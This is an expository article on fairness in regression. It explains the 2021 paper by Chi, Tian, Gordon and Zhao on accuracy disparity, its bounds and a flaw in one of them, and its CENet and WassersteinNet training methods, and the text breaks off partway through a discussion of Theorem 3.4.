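# Accuracy disparity in regression: the 2021 paper by Chi, Tian, Gordon and Zhao

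## What is accuracy disparity, and what had Zhao's earlier work shown about it?

Accuracy disparity is a difference in how well a predictive model works for different groups of people. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found notable differences in accuracy across race and gender in several image classification systems. In *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression*, Chi, Tian and colleagues (2021) studied the problem in regression, where a model predicts a number, such as a medical bill or a crime rate, instead of a category. They asked why such a model is less accurate for one group than for another, and whether a change in training can help when collecting more data is too slow or expensive. They proved bounds that trace the gap to differences in the groups' true values, and to differences in the model's predictions for people from different groups who have the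 same true value. They also proposed two training methods, CENet and WassersteinNet, which narrowed the gap in their experiments, though one did so much more reliably than the other.

Two of the four authors, Han Zhao and Geoffrey Gordon, had already studied accuracy disparity in classification, and the regression paper built on their findings.

### Group error, error gap and the rival criteria

Take a model that predicts how much a person will spend on health care next year, which is the example that Chi and colleagues use. Write $X$ for the model's inputs (age, diagnoses and so on), $Y$ for the true spending, $h(X)$ for the prediction, and $A$ for the sensitive attribute, a group label such as gender or race with the values 0 and 1. The group error is the mean squared miss within one group:

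$$\mathrm{Err}_a(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[(Y-h(X))^2 \mid A=a\right].$$

The error gap is $|\mathrm{Err}_0(h)-\mathrm{Err}_1(h)|$, and a model satisfies accuracy parity when the gap is zero. If every prediction for group 0 is off by 1,000 dollars and every prediction for group 1 is off by 3,000, the group errors are 1 and 9 in squared thousands of dollars, so the error gap is 8.

Squaring errors gives extra weight to large ones and removes the distinction between overestimates and underestimates. A model that overestimates every woman's spending by 2,000 dollars and underestimates every man's by 2,000 has an error gap of zero, even though an insurer who used it to set payments would treat the two groups differently. A model that is very inaccurate for both groups can also have a gap of zero, as long as its error is the same for each. Researchers still use the measure. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy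 Frontier* (2025) adopts the same difference and identifies it, for regression, with an existing criterion called Equalized Loss.

Chi and colleagues study a setting in which the training procedure has access to $A$ but the finished model does not. Leaving $A$ out of the inputs does not remove accuracy disparity, because other inputs correlate with $A$.

Accuracy parity has two well-known alternatives. Statistical parity (or demographic parity) requires the predictions to have the same distribution in both groups, so the share of women with a forecast above 5,000 dollars must equal the share of men, and likewise at every other threshold. Equalized odds requires this only among people with the same true value. For example, among those who go on to spend 5,000 dollars, the forecasts for women and men must have the same distribution.

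A perfect predictor, for which $h(X)=Y$ every time, illustrates the difference. Its error is zero for both groups, so it satisfies accuracy parity. It also satisfies equalized odds, since everyone who spends 5,000 dollars gets a forecast of 5,000. But its forecasts have the same distribution as the true values, so if women spend more than men, it violates statistical parity, and restoring parity would require making some forecasts wrong. In *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026) argue that full statistical parity is often too restrictive for regression because it can greatly reduce accuracy, and they propose enforcing it only at chosen quantiles or thresholds.

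### Two distances between distributions

The theory needs a number for how far apart two distributions are, and it uses two different ones.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, $d_{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_E |P(E)-Q(E)|$. For a yes-or-no label, the distance between two groups' label distributions equals the difference in their base rates, where a base rate is the share of a group with the label "yes". For example, if the label is whether a person has high medical costs, and 30% of group 0 and 10% of group 1 do, the distance is 0.2.

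Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Say half of group 0 spends 1,000 dollars and half spends 3,000, while half of group 1 spends 1,000 and half spends 5,000. The cheapest rearrangement moves half of the probability by 2,000 dollars, which gives a distance of 1,000 dollars. The total variation distance here is 0.5. Now replace the 5,000 with 50,000. Total variation stays at 0.5, because it registers only that the values differ, while the Wasserstein distance jumps to 23,500 dollars. (An equivalent definition takes the largest difference in averages, between the two distributions, that any function with slope at most 1 can produce. That version matters for training, since a neural network can learn an approximation to such a function.)

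### What statistical parity costs a classifier

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, studied classifiers whose labels and predictions are both 0 or 1. The squared error is then 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the group error is the group's error rate. They proved that if a classifier satisfies statistical parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates. The proof takes three steps, in which $Y_a$ and $\widehat{Y}_a$ are the labels and predictions in group $a$.

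1. Within a group, the share of positive predictions can differ from the share of positive labels only through mistakes, and one mistake shifts the count by one person at most. So $d_{TV}(Y_a,\widehat{Y}_a)\le \mathrm{Err}_a$.
2. Under statistical parity the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so $d_{TV}(\widehat{Y}_0,\widehat{Y}_1)=0$.
3. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from $Y_0$ to $Y_1$ directly is never longer than going by way of the predictions:

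$$d_{TV}(Y_0,Y_1)\le d_{TV}(Y_0,\widehat{Y}_0)+d_{TV}(\widehat{Y}_0,\widehat{Y}_1)+d_{TV}(\widehat{Y}_1,Y_1)\le \mathrm{Err}_0+0+\mathrm{Err}_1.$$

The left-hand side is the difference in base rates, which completes the proof. So at least one group has an error rate of half that difference or more, whatever the algorithm. If parity holds only approximately, the lower bound on the sum of the two groups' error rates drops by the statistical parity gap, which is the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions.

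The bound cannot be improved in general. When the label coincides with group membership, a classifier that always predicts "yes" is wrong about everyone in one group and nobody in the other, so the errors sum to 1, which equals the bound. In the journal version of *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2022) also constructed a randomized classifier that is both fair and as accurate as fairness allows, given access to each group's best possible classifier.

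All of this concerns the sum of the two errors. For the gap between them, Zhao and Gordon proved a separate result, an error decomposition:

$$|\mathrm{Err}_0-\mathrm{Err}_1|\le (n_0+n_1)+d_{TV}(X_0,X_1)+\min_{a}\,\mathbb{E}_a\left|h_0^*-h_1^*\right|.$$

Here $h_a^*$ is the best decision rule for group $a$. The noise $n_a$ is that rule's error rate, which can be above zero because people with identical inputs can have different labels. The middle term is the distance between the two groups' inputs, and the last is how often the two best rules disagree, measured on whichever group gives the smaller figure.

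A neural network computes a representation $Z$ from the input in its early layers and bases its prediction on $Z$. If those layers were trained to give $Z$ the same distribution in both groups, the middle term, now written for $Z$ instead of $X$, would be zero. Zhao and Gordon concluded that this leads to accuracy parity if the data contain no noise and the best rules are close. Chi and colleagues point out that matching the distributions can raise the noise and drive the best rules apart, and that nobody can check whether this has happened, because nobody knows the best rules or has a tractable way to approximate them on the learned features.

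Suppose, as an extreme case, that $Z$ is the same for every person. The groups are then perfectly aligned, but $Z$ contains no information. If fewer than half of each group have the label "yes", the most accurate classifier predicts "no" for everyone. Its error rate in each group is that group's base rate, so its error gap equals the difference in base rates.

### The Adult income experiment

Zhao and Gordon tried alignment on the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether a person earns at least 50,000 dollars a year, with gender as the sensitive attribute. The base rates are 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women. They trained an ordinary network on about 30,000 people and tested it on about 15,000 others. Then they added a discriminator, a second network that learns to predict gender from the representation, and trained the main network to make the discriminator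 fail. A coefficient $\rho$ sets the weight given to making the discriminator fail.

| Training | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Error gap | Statistical parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.115 | 0.189 |
| $\rho=0.1$ | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.116 | 0.190 |
| $\rho=1$ | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.106 | 0.113 |
| $\rho=5$ | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.106 | 0.032 |
| $\rho=50$ | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.112 | 0.028 |

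At the strongest setting, the statistical parity gap had fallen from 0.189 to 0.028, but the error gap had only fallen from 0.115 to 0.112. Zhao and Gordon describe the error gap as gradually decreasing, which overstates the trend, since the gap rose again at the end. Calculated from the sums and differences, the error rate rose from 0.195 to about 0.236 for men and from 0.080 to about 0.124 for women. Both groups lost roughly four percentage points of accuracy, so the gap between them barely changed.

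Overall error rose from 0.157 to 0.201. Predicting "low income" for everybody gives an error of about 0.246, so the strongest setting eliminated half of the network's advantage over that trivial rule. Most of this loss was avoidable, because at $\rho=5$ the parity gap was already down to 0.032, with an overall error of 0.166.

The lower bound did not make the loss unavoidable either. On Adult, it requires a summed error of at least 0.197 under exact parity, and the network without any discriminator already had a summed error of 0.275. The results are consistent with the theorem but barely test it. They are better evidence on whether alignment reduces accuracy disparity, and that result is close to negative. Zhao and Gordon attribute the persistent error gap to noise and to the difference between the groups' best rules. This fits their decomposition, but they measured neither.

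### Aligning each label separately

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019; published at ICLR 2020) took the next step. It matched high-earning men with high-earning women and low-earning men with low-earning women, instead of matching all men with all women. Under this approach, called conditional alignment, the representation has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same true label. The paper's method, CFAIR, trains one discriminator to predict gender among people whose true label is 0 and another among people whose true label is 1, and trains the main network against both.

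If the alignment is perfect, any classifier that uses the representation satisfies equalized odds. Its rates of positive predictions for the two groups can still differ by up to the difference in base rates. That is enough to reduce the 2019 lower bound on the summed error to zero, so the theorem no longer rules out an accurate classifier.

CFAIR also changes what the classifier itself minimizes. In place of the ordinary error rate it uses the balanced error rate, which Zhao and colleagues define as the false-positive rate plus the false-negative rate. Mistakes on the rare label then count as much, in total, as mistakes on the common one. (In practice they weight each example's loss by the inverse frequency of its label.) They proved that for any classifier

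$$\text{error gap}\le \text{base-rate difference}\times\text{balanced error rate}+2\times\text{equalized-odds gap},$$

where the equalized-odds gap is the larger of two differences between the groups, one in false-positive rates and the other in true-positive rates. Every quantity on the right except the base-rate difference is something that training can push down, and none of them involves the unknown best rules. That is what the 2019 decomposition lacked.

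The bound is loose, and Zhao and colleagues give an exact formula for the case where equalized odds holds. Both groups then share the same false-positive rate (FPR) and false-negative rate (FNR), and they differ only in how many members are exposed to each, so

$$\text{error gap}=\text{base-rate difference}\times|\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FNR}|.$$

Suppose, with invented rates, that a classifier on Adult satisfies equalized odds by missing 40% of high earners and wrongly flagging 5% of low earners in each group. The error gap between the groups is about 0.07, and the overall error is about 0.14. If both rates are 20% instead, the gap is zero, but the overall error rises to 0.20. Equalized odds alone therefore does not guarantee accuracy parity, and balancing the two kinds of mistake can raise the overall error when one label is much rarer.

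The experiment on Adult gave much the same result. CFAIR at its strongest setting brought the error gap almost to zero, with a clearly higher summed error, while every other method that Zhao and colleagues tried left a gap of around 0.12. One of those methods was a variant of CFAIR that kept the two discriminators but trained its classifier on the ordinary loss. This variant achieved a small equalized-odds gap, but conditional alignment alone did not close the error gap on this dataset, and the balanced loss seems to have made the difference. Only about a quarter of the people in Adult have the high-income label, and one would expect balancing to matter most, and to raise the error most, when the labels are uneven.

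On a second dataset, COMPAS, the task is to predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend within two years. The base rate of reoffending was 47% overall, 40.0% for white defendants and 52.9% for Black defendants. CFAIR again reduced the error gap, this time with the smallest loss of accuracy among the fairness methods compared.

Chi and colleagues wanted to extend conditional alignment to regression, without the balanced loss, which has no direct equivalent when there are no false positives or negatives to count. Conditional alignment needs one discriminator for each value of the label, which means two for a yes-or-no label but infinitely many for a quantity like health spending. A large dataset would not help much. Perhaps only one person in it spent exactly $4,217.35, and a discriminator for that amount would have one example to learn from and nobody in the other group to compare it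 with.

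## Why can a regression model be less accurate for one group?

Chi and colleagues answer with a lower bound on the sum of the two groups' errors and an upper bound on the gap between them. The lower bound is correct. The upper bound, which motivates their training methods, is false as stated, but a small change fixes it. Neither bound supports the paper's claim that disparity is inevitable when the groups' label distributions differ.

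### The lower bound on the summed error

Zhao and Gordon's proof for classifiers relied on the fact that, within a group, the total variation distance between the distributions of labels and predictions is no larger than the error rate. This fails in regression. Suppose every true value is a whole number of dollars and every forecast is 50 cents too high. The squared error is only 0.25, but no forecast equals any true value, so the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. The Wasserstein distance, written $W_1$, is only 50 cents. Chi and colleagues therefore use $W_1$ instead and keep the three-step structure of the argument.

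1. Pairing each person's true value with that person's own prediction is one way of moving the label distribution onto the prediction distribution. The cheapest way costs no more, so $W_1(Y_a,\widehat{Y}_a)\le\mathbb{E}_a|Y-h(X)|$. An average miss is never larger than the root of the average squared miss, so this is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{Err}_a}$.
2. The Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, which gives $W_1(Y_0,Y_1)\le\sqrt{\mathrm{Err}_0}+W_1(\widehat{Y}_0,\widehat{Y}_1)+\sqrt{\mathrm{Err}_1}$.
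3. For any non-negative numbers, $(\sqrt{a}+\sqrt{b})^2\le 2(a+b)$. Rearranging and squaring then gives

$$\mathrm{Err}_0+\mathrm{Err}_1\ge\tfrac12\Big[\big(W_1(Y_0,Y_1)-W_1(\widehat{Y}_0,\widehat{Y}_1)\big)_+\Big]^2,$$

where the plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero.

Suppose all labels are 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1, so the label distributions are a distance of 1 apart. A model that predicts 0.5 for everyone has an error of 0.25 in each group. The errors sum to 0.5, which is exactly the bound, and the error gap is zero. A perfect predictor's predictions are as far apart as the labels, so the bound is zero. As in classification, the inequality gives a minimum total error when the groups' predictions are made similar, but it doesn't determine how that error is divided between the groups.

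Under statistical parity the predictions have the same distribution, and the bound becomes half the squared distance between the label distributions. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, sharpened this case to

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{Err}_0}+\sqrt{\mathrm{Err}_1}\ge W_2(Y_0,Y_1).$$

$W_2$ is the square root of the average squared distance that probability moves, so it is never smaller than $W_1$. In the earlier spending example, where half of the probability moves by 2,000 dollars, $W_1$ is 1,000 dollars and $W_2$ is about 1,414. Using $W_2$ instead of $W_1$ therefore doubles the lower bound on the summed error, from 0.5 to 1 in squared thousands of dollars. The journal version, Zhao (2023), states the result for "attribute-blind" models, which, like those of Chi and colleagues, do not take $A$ as an input.

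Zhao gives a case that meets the sharper bound. The inputs have the same distribution in both groups, and the true value is some function of the inputs, with 1 subtracted in group 0 and 1 added in group 1. Predicting the function itself gives each group an error of 1, so the error gap is again zero.

### The upper bound on the gap, and a counterexample

For the upper bound, Chi and colleagues assume that all labels and predictions lie between $-M$ and $M$. Write $m_a(y)$ for the average prediction among members of group $a$ whose true value is $y$. The theorem is

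$$|\mathrm{Err}_0-\mathrm{Err}_1|\le 8M^2\,d_{TV}(Y_0,Y_1)+3M\,\min_a\,\mathbb{E}_a\big|m_0(Y)-m_1(Y)\big|.$$

The label term, whose coefficient is $8M^2$, depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The prediction term, whose coefficient is $3M$, measures how much the model's predictions differ between groups for people with the same true value, and training can reduce it. The equalized-odds gap plays the same role in Zhao and colleagues' classification bound.

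The proof uses an imaginary group that has group 1's true values but, at each true value, group 0's predictions. Group 0 and the imaginary group differ only in how often each true value occurs. Since all the quantities are bounded, this changes the error by at most a multiple of the total variation distance. Chi and colleagues bound the parts of the squared error separately and get a multiple of $8M^2$, but treating it as a single quantity between 0 and $4M^2$ would give $4M^2$. The imaginary group and group 1 have the same true values and differ only in their predictions. The squared error is $h^2-2yh+y^2$, and the $y^2$ part cancels when one group's error is subtracted from the other's. The proof bounds the change in $2yh$ by $2M$ times the average difference in mean prediction, and the change in $h^2$ by $M$ times the same difference.

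The bound on $h^2$ is wrong. Suppose every label in both groups is 0, and the model predicts 0 for everyone in group 0, $M$ for half of group 1 and $-M$ for the other half. The label distributions are identical and the average prediction is 0 in both groups, so the theorem gives a gap of zero. But the error is 0 in group 0 and $M^2$ in group 1. In the health-spending example, this would happen if everyone spent 5,000 dollars and the model predicted 5,000 for every woman, 2,000 for half the men and 8,000 for the other half. The average forecast for men would be correct, but each one would be off by 3,000 dollars.

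The mistake is to write $h^2$ as $h$ times $h$ and replace one factor with its largest value, $M$. This would be valid in an average of non-negative quantities, but here the replacement is made in a difference between two groups, where positive and negative parts can cancel. In the example, the groups' averages of $h^2$ differ by $M^2$, but after the replacement the difference is $M\times(0-0) = 0$.

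The constant $3M$ is also too small. Suppose $M=1$, every label is $-1$, and the model predicts 1 for everyone in group 0 and 0.9 for everyone in group 1. The squared errors are 4 and 3.61, so the gap is 0.39, which exceeds the theorem's upper bound of 0.3.

The step is valid when predictions are 0 or 1, because then $h^2=h$ and the average determines the whole distribution. Predictions that can take any numerical value may have the right average but a wide spread around it, and squared error depends on that spread.

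The repair is to compare whole distributions instead of averages. A prediction and a label are never more than $2M$ apart, so at a fixed true value the squared error changes by at most $4M$ for each unit that the prediction moves. By the slope definition of the Wasserstein distance, the two groups' errors at that true value then differ by at most $4M$ times the distance between their prediction distributions there. This gives

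$$|\mathrm{Err}_0-\mathrm{Err}_1|\le 8M^2\,d_{TV}(Y_0,Y_1)+4M\,\min_a\,\mathbb{E}_a\Big[W_1\big(\widehat{Y}_0^{\,Y},\widehat{Y}_1^{\,Y}\big)\Big],$$

where $\widehat{Y}_a^{\,y}$ stands for the predictions in group $a$ among people whose true value is $y$. In the example with predictions of $M$ and $-M$, the new prediction term is $4M^2$, well above the gap of $M^2$. In the example with predictions of 1 and 0.9 it is 0.4, against a gap of 0.39. Moving 0.9 closer to 1 brings the two closer still, so no constant below $4M$ would do.

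Chi and colleagues state the theorem the same way in the conference proceedings and in the longer version with the proofs. Correcting it does little to weaken their methods, which try to match the representation's whole distribution across groups at each true value. If the distributions match, the corrected prediction term is also zero. Matching only the average predictions would not guarantee this.

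Even after the repair, the bound is loose. Squared error is at most $4M^2$, so the gap cannot exceed $4M^2$ either. The label term alone is larger than that once the total variation distance is above one half.

Zhao avoids total variation by starting from individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly. Formally, $|h(x)-h(x')|\le\rho\|x-x'\|$ for any two people with inputs $x$ and $x'$, where the constant $\rho$ limits how fast predictions can change. People with similar inputs and true values then have similar absolute errors. So the groups' mean absolute errors differ by at most $\sqrt{\rho^2+1}$ times the Wasserstein distance between their joint distributions of inputs and true values. For squared error, the bound is multiplied by at most $4M$ when labels and predictions lie between $-M$ and $M$. Individual fairness therefore guarantees approximate accuracy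 parity when the groups are similar, but this guarantee weakens as the groups differ more.

Zhao addresses dissimilar groups by learning a representation that brings them closer. One experiment, on a dataset of law students, penalized the Wasserstein distance between the groups' representations. Raising the penalty from its weakest setting to its strongest reduced the error gap from 0.011 to 0.006, while overall error rose from 0.034 to 0.035. This is a better result than Zhao and Gordon had on Adult, though it comes from one dataset and five runs per setting.

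### Is disparity inevitable when the labels differ?

Chi and colleagues write in their introduction that models trained to minimize overall error "will inevitably lead to accuracy disparity" if the label distributions or conditional representations differ across groups. They repeat the claim about label distributions in their conclusion.

Differences between groups do not necessarily make a model less accurate for one of them. For example, if the input $X$ equals the true value $Y$ and the model predicts $X$, the error is zero for both groups, however much they differ. An upper bound on the accuracy gap limits its size but does not imply that a gap must exist.

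Chi and colleagues support the claim with a diagram that has one group's error on each axis. The lower bound is a line that the two errors must stay above, and the upper bound is a strip around the diagonal where the errors are equal. They argue that a model with the least overall error can at best reach one of the two bottom corners of the resulting region, where the errors are unequal. But both bounds depend on the model's predictions, so the lines move when the model changes. For a perfect predictor, the lower line passes through the origin. Nothing guarantees that any model reaches a corner. Even with fixed lines, the argument would need groups of different sizes, because if the sizes are equal, every point on the bottom edge has the same overall error, including the point where the group errors are equal.

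Accuracy parity is in fact easy to reach for anyone who does not care about accuracy. Chi and colleagues prove that a constant prediction achieves it when $Y$ has the same mean and the same mean square in both groups. A constant $c$ has the error $\mathbb{E}_a[Y^2]-2c\,\mathbb{E}_a[Y]+c^2$, which is then the same for both. They add that the condition rarely holds in practice. But the formula also shows that whenever the two means differ, some constant equalizes the errors:

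$$c=\frac{\mathbb{E}_0[Y^2]-\mathbb{E}_1[Y^2]}{2\,(\mathbb{E}_0[Y]-\mathbb{E}_1[Y])}.$$

If spending in thousands of dollars has mean 3 and variance 1 in group 0, and mean 5 and variance 4 in group 1, then predicting 4.75 for everyone gives both groups a mean squared error of about 4.06. This model is a poor choice, since predicting 3 for everyone in group 0 would lower that group's error to 1.

Minimizing overall error can favor the larger group when the inputs contain too little information. In the earlier example, all labels are 0 in group 0 and 1 in group 1. If the inputs are unrelated to group membership and 70% of people are in group 0, the prediction with the least overall error is 0.3, and the group errors are 0.09 and 0.49. If the groups are equally large, the best prediction is 0.5 and there is no gap, even though the label distributions are just as far apart. Zhao makes a related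 point that statistical parity can greatly reduce accuracy for a small minority while hardly changing the overall error.

### The gap that remains after perfect alignment

Suppose that conditional alignment has succeeded completely. People with the same true value then get predictions with the same distribution, whichever group they belong to, and so they have the same expected squared error. Call it $r(y)$. Each group's error is the average of $r$ over that group's own label distribution, so

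$$\text{error gap}=\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_0[r(Y)]-\mathbb{E}_1[r(Y)]\,\Big|.$$

A gap can remain only if some true values are harder to predict than others and the harder ones are more common in one group. For example, let the squared error be 0.25 for high true values and 0.04 for low ones, and let high values make up 30% of group 0 and 10% of group 1. The group errors are

$$0.3\times0.25+0.7\times0.04=0.103\quad\text{and}\quad 0.1\times0.25+0.9\times0.04=0.061,$$

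which leaves a gap of 0.042. That equals the difference in the share of high values, 0.2, times the difference in difficulty, 0.21. With labels and predictions of 0 or 1, $r(1)$ is the false-negative rate and $r(0)$ the false-positive rate, and the formula becomes the identity that Zhao and colleagues had found for classifiers under equalized odds.

For comparison, the label term in Chi and colleagues' theorem would be 1.6 in this example, with $M=1$. The exact formula is also more useful for diagnosis, because it shows that making a model's errors more even across true values can close the remaining gap, even though the label distributions are fixed.

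### Noisy features and missing information

Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, give one reason why some true values are harder to predict. They study linear regression with unlimited data, where the true value depends on some feature in the same way for everyone, but the model receives only a measurement of that feature, with equally large noise for everyone. An exam score, for instance, is a noisy measurement of what a student knows. Because part of the variation in the measurements is noise, the least-squares line is flatter than the true one and pulls predictions toward the overall average. People far from the average get the largest errors.

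In their illustration, the true value equals the feature. Two thirds of people belong to a group with mean 1 and variance 0.5, one third to a group with mean 4 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 1. The fitted line has a slope of 8/11 instead of 1. For a single feature that equals the true value, their general formula reduces to

$$\text{error gap}=\lambda^2\left|\Delta\sigma^2-(p_1-p_0)(\Delta\mu)^2\right|,$$

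where $\lambda$ is the share of noise in the variance of the measurements (here 3/11), $\Delta\sigma^2$ and $\Delta\mu$ are the differences between the groups' variances and means, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the groups' shares of the population. The errors come to about 0.64 for the larger group and 0.90 for the smaller one. Most of the gap of 0.26 comes from the difference in means together with the difference in size.

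This model already satisfies equalized odds. For people with the same true value, the noise has the same distribution in both groups and the model uses the same line, so the predictions also have the same distribution. Conditional alignment would therefore not remove any of the 0.26 gap.

If the model could also use group membership, the errors would fall to 0.34 and 0.52, and the gap between them to 0.18. But two people from different groups with the same measurement would then get predictions 1.8 apart.

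Khani and Liang also added noise to the features of real datasets. The error gap grew in data on crime rates in US communities, where the groups differ a lot, but not in data on law students divided by sex, where the groups are similar. Since the theory already assumes unlimited data, collecting more of the same data would not help. Khani and Liang suggest measuring features repeatedly to estimate the noise and correct for it.

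*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) had already split the error gap into differences in noise, bias and variance, including for squared error. Noise is again the error of the best possible prediction from the available inputs. Bias is the error from a model that differs systematically from that best prediction, usually because the model is too simple. Variance is the error that comes from chance differences between training samples. The expected gap equals the absolute value of the sum of the groups' differences in noise, bias and variance. More informative variables can reduce noise, a more flexible model can reduce bias, and more training examples can reduce variance.

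Two of these remedies need new data, which Chi and colleagues wanted to do without. Their bound is also more practical because it uses only labels and predictions, while noise and bias are hard to estimate when there are many inputs. But Chen and colleagues proved that if the noise differs between the groups, no model can have an expected gap of zero without new information or some added bias or variance. In Khani and Liang's illustration, where the values are normally distributed, the noise is about 0.33 for the larger group and 0.50 for the smaller one. A model that is equally accurate for both must have an error of at least 0.50 in each, so its predictions for the larger group are worse than they could be with the same data.

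## How do the two training methods try to close the gap?

Chi and colleagues train a single discriminator that takes the true value as an extra input alongside the representation, instead of training a separate discriminator for each true value. The discriminator can then learn to predict the group of someone who spent 4,217.35 dollars from people who spent about 4,200, provided that the relation between representation and group changes gradually with spending. CENet and WassersteinNet both work this way but score the discriminator differently.

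### One training step

Training uses three small networks. The encoder $g$ computes the representation $Z$ from the inputs, the predictor $h$ computes the prediction from $Z$, and the discriminator $f$ receives $Z$ and $Y$. The encoder and predictor together have two or three layers, and the discriminator has a hidden layer of 7 to 100 units, depending on the dataset. One step of CENet on a batch of people goes as follows.

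1. The encoder turns each person's inputs into $Z$.
2. The predictor turns $Z$ into a prediction, whose squared error is the first loss.
3. The discriminator outputs a probability that the person belongs to group 1. The second loss is its cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the person's actual group.
4. The predictor's weights change so as to lower the squared error, and the discriminator's weights so as to lower the cross-entropy. The encoder's weights change so as to lower the squared error and raise the cross-entropy.

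The conflict in step 4 comes from a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator, which Ganin and colleagues described in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015). The layer leaves $Z$ unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-1$ in the backward pass, so ordinary gradient descent pushes the two networks in opposite directions. A weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and alignment, and with $\lambda=0$ training is ordinary regression. The finished model consists of only the encoder and predictor, so it needs neither $A$ nor $Y$ to make predictions.

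Chi and colleagues describe the contest as a game. Alice, the encoder, sees the inputs and sends features to Bob, the discriminator. Bob also learns the true values from an outside source and tries to guess each person's group. Alice cannot fool him completely. If 80% of the people who spent over $10,000 are women, Bob can guess "woman" for all of them and be right 80% of the time without looking at the features. At best, Alice can send features that don't help Bob improve on such guesses.

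Giving the discriminator the true values of $Y$ changes what information the encoder needs to remove. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment on Adult, the discriminator received only the representation. High income was more common among men, so a representation that predicted income well also helped to predict gender, and the encoder had to sacrifice some of that information. When the discriminator already has $Y$, the encoder can include any information about $Y$ that it extracts from the inputs without helping the discriminator predict the group.

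### CENet

CENet's objective is

$$\min_{g,h}\ \max_f\ \ \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-h(Z))^2\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(A\,\|\,f(Z,Y)\big),\qquad Z=g(X),$$

where CE is the discriminator's cross-entropy. Theorem 3.3 concerns the contest over the cross-entropy, without the squared error. It states that at equilibrium $Z$ is independent of $A$ once $Y$ is known, which is conditional alignment.

To see why, hold the encoder fixed and consider everyone with a particular $Z$ and $Y$. If a share $q$ of them belongs to group 1 and the discriminator outputs $p$, its average loss on them is $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p=q$. The best discriminator therefore outputs the true probability of group 1 given $Z$ and $Y$. Its loss is the conditional entropy $H(A\mid Z,Y)$, the uncertainty about the group that remains when both are known, and this splits into two parts:

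$$H(A\mid Z,Y)=H(A\mid Y)-I(A;Z\mid Y).$$

The first part is the uncertainty about the group that remains when only the true value is known. It depends only on the data, so the encoder cannot change it. The second part, the conditional mutual information, measures how much information about the group $Z$ adds to that in $Y$. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $Z$ has the same distribution in both groups at every true value. CENet therefore minimizes the squared error plus $\lambda\,I(A;Z\mid Y)$, up to a constant, when the discriminator is the best possible.

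This argument holds only if the discriminator can represent any function of $Z$ and $Y$. A network with a few dozen hidden units may miss real differences. Its loss is then higher than $H(A\mid Z,Y)$, so a high loss alone doesn't show whether the representation is well aligned or the discriminator is weak.

A representation that is the same for everyone also satisfies the theorem, and only the squared-error term rules it out. Because of that term, the optimal encoder for a given $\lambda$ may keep some information about the group if that lowers the squared error enough.

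CENet may also need a much larger $\lambda$ to protect a small group. The mutual information cannot exceed the initial uncertainty about group membership, which is 0.693 (in natural logarithms) when the groups are equally large but only 0.056 when one is 1% of the population. The error gap, however, gives both groups the same weight regardless of size.

The same penalty can also be hard to train against. Suppose everyone has the same true value, and $Z$ is 0 throughout group 0 and $\theta$ throughout group 1. An ideal discriminator separates the groups perfectly whether $\theta$ is 5 or 0.05, so moving the groups closer doesn't reduce the penalty until they coincide. A real discriminator's output changes more gradually, but when its predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1, it still passes almost no gradient back to the encoder. The Wasserstein distance in this example is $|\theta|$, which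 falls steadily as the groups get closer.

### WassersteinNet

WassersteinNet replaces the cross-entropy with that distance:

$$\min_{g,h}\ \max_{\|f\|_L\le 1}\ \ \mathbb{E}\big[(Y-h(Z))^2\big]+\lambda\,\Big|\mathbb{E}_0[f(Z,Y)]-\mathbb{E}_1[f(Z,Y)]\Big|.$$

The discriminator now outputs a score instead of a probability, and training makes its average score differ as much as possible between the groups. The Lipschitz condition $\|f\|_L\le1$ limits the discriminator's slope to at most 1. The largest possible difference is then the Wasserstein distance between the groups' joint distributions of $Z$ and $Y$. Without the condition, the discriminator could increase the difference indefinitely by scaling up its scores. Chi and colleagues prefer this distance for optimization because it changes continuously with the networks' weights.

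They enforce the limit by weight clipping, which keeps every discriminator weight between $-c$ and $c$. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou had used clipping in *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) to train networks that generate images. They called it "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint" but kept it because it was simple and already worked well. Gulrajani and colleagues later found in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) that clipping biases the discriminator toward very simple functions. Their alternative, a gradient penalty, increases the training loss when the discriminator's slope departs from 1.

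Clipping also changes the scale of the estimated distance, because it limits the discriminator's slope, but not to 1. The scale matters in WassersteinNet, which balances the distance against the squared error, but not in image generation, where the distance is the only loss. A discriminator with one hidden layer of $n$ units and weights between $-c$ and $c$ has a slope of at most $nc^2$ in any one input. With the settings that Chi and colleagues list, this limit is 0.0015 for Adult (60 units, $c=0.005$), 0.0004 for their crime data and 0.4 for their law school data. The same $\lambda$ can therefore have an effect a thousand times stronger on one dataset than on another, and it is not comparable with the $\lambda$ in CENet.

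### Where Theorem 3.4 fails

According to Theorem 3.4, an encoder that minimizes the joint Wasserstein distance achieves conditional alignment. This is true if the two groups have the same label distribution, because a constant $Z$ then brings the distance to zero. The minimum is therefore zero, and at zero the joint distributions are identical. If the label distributions differ, the theorem can fail, as a small example shows.

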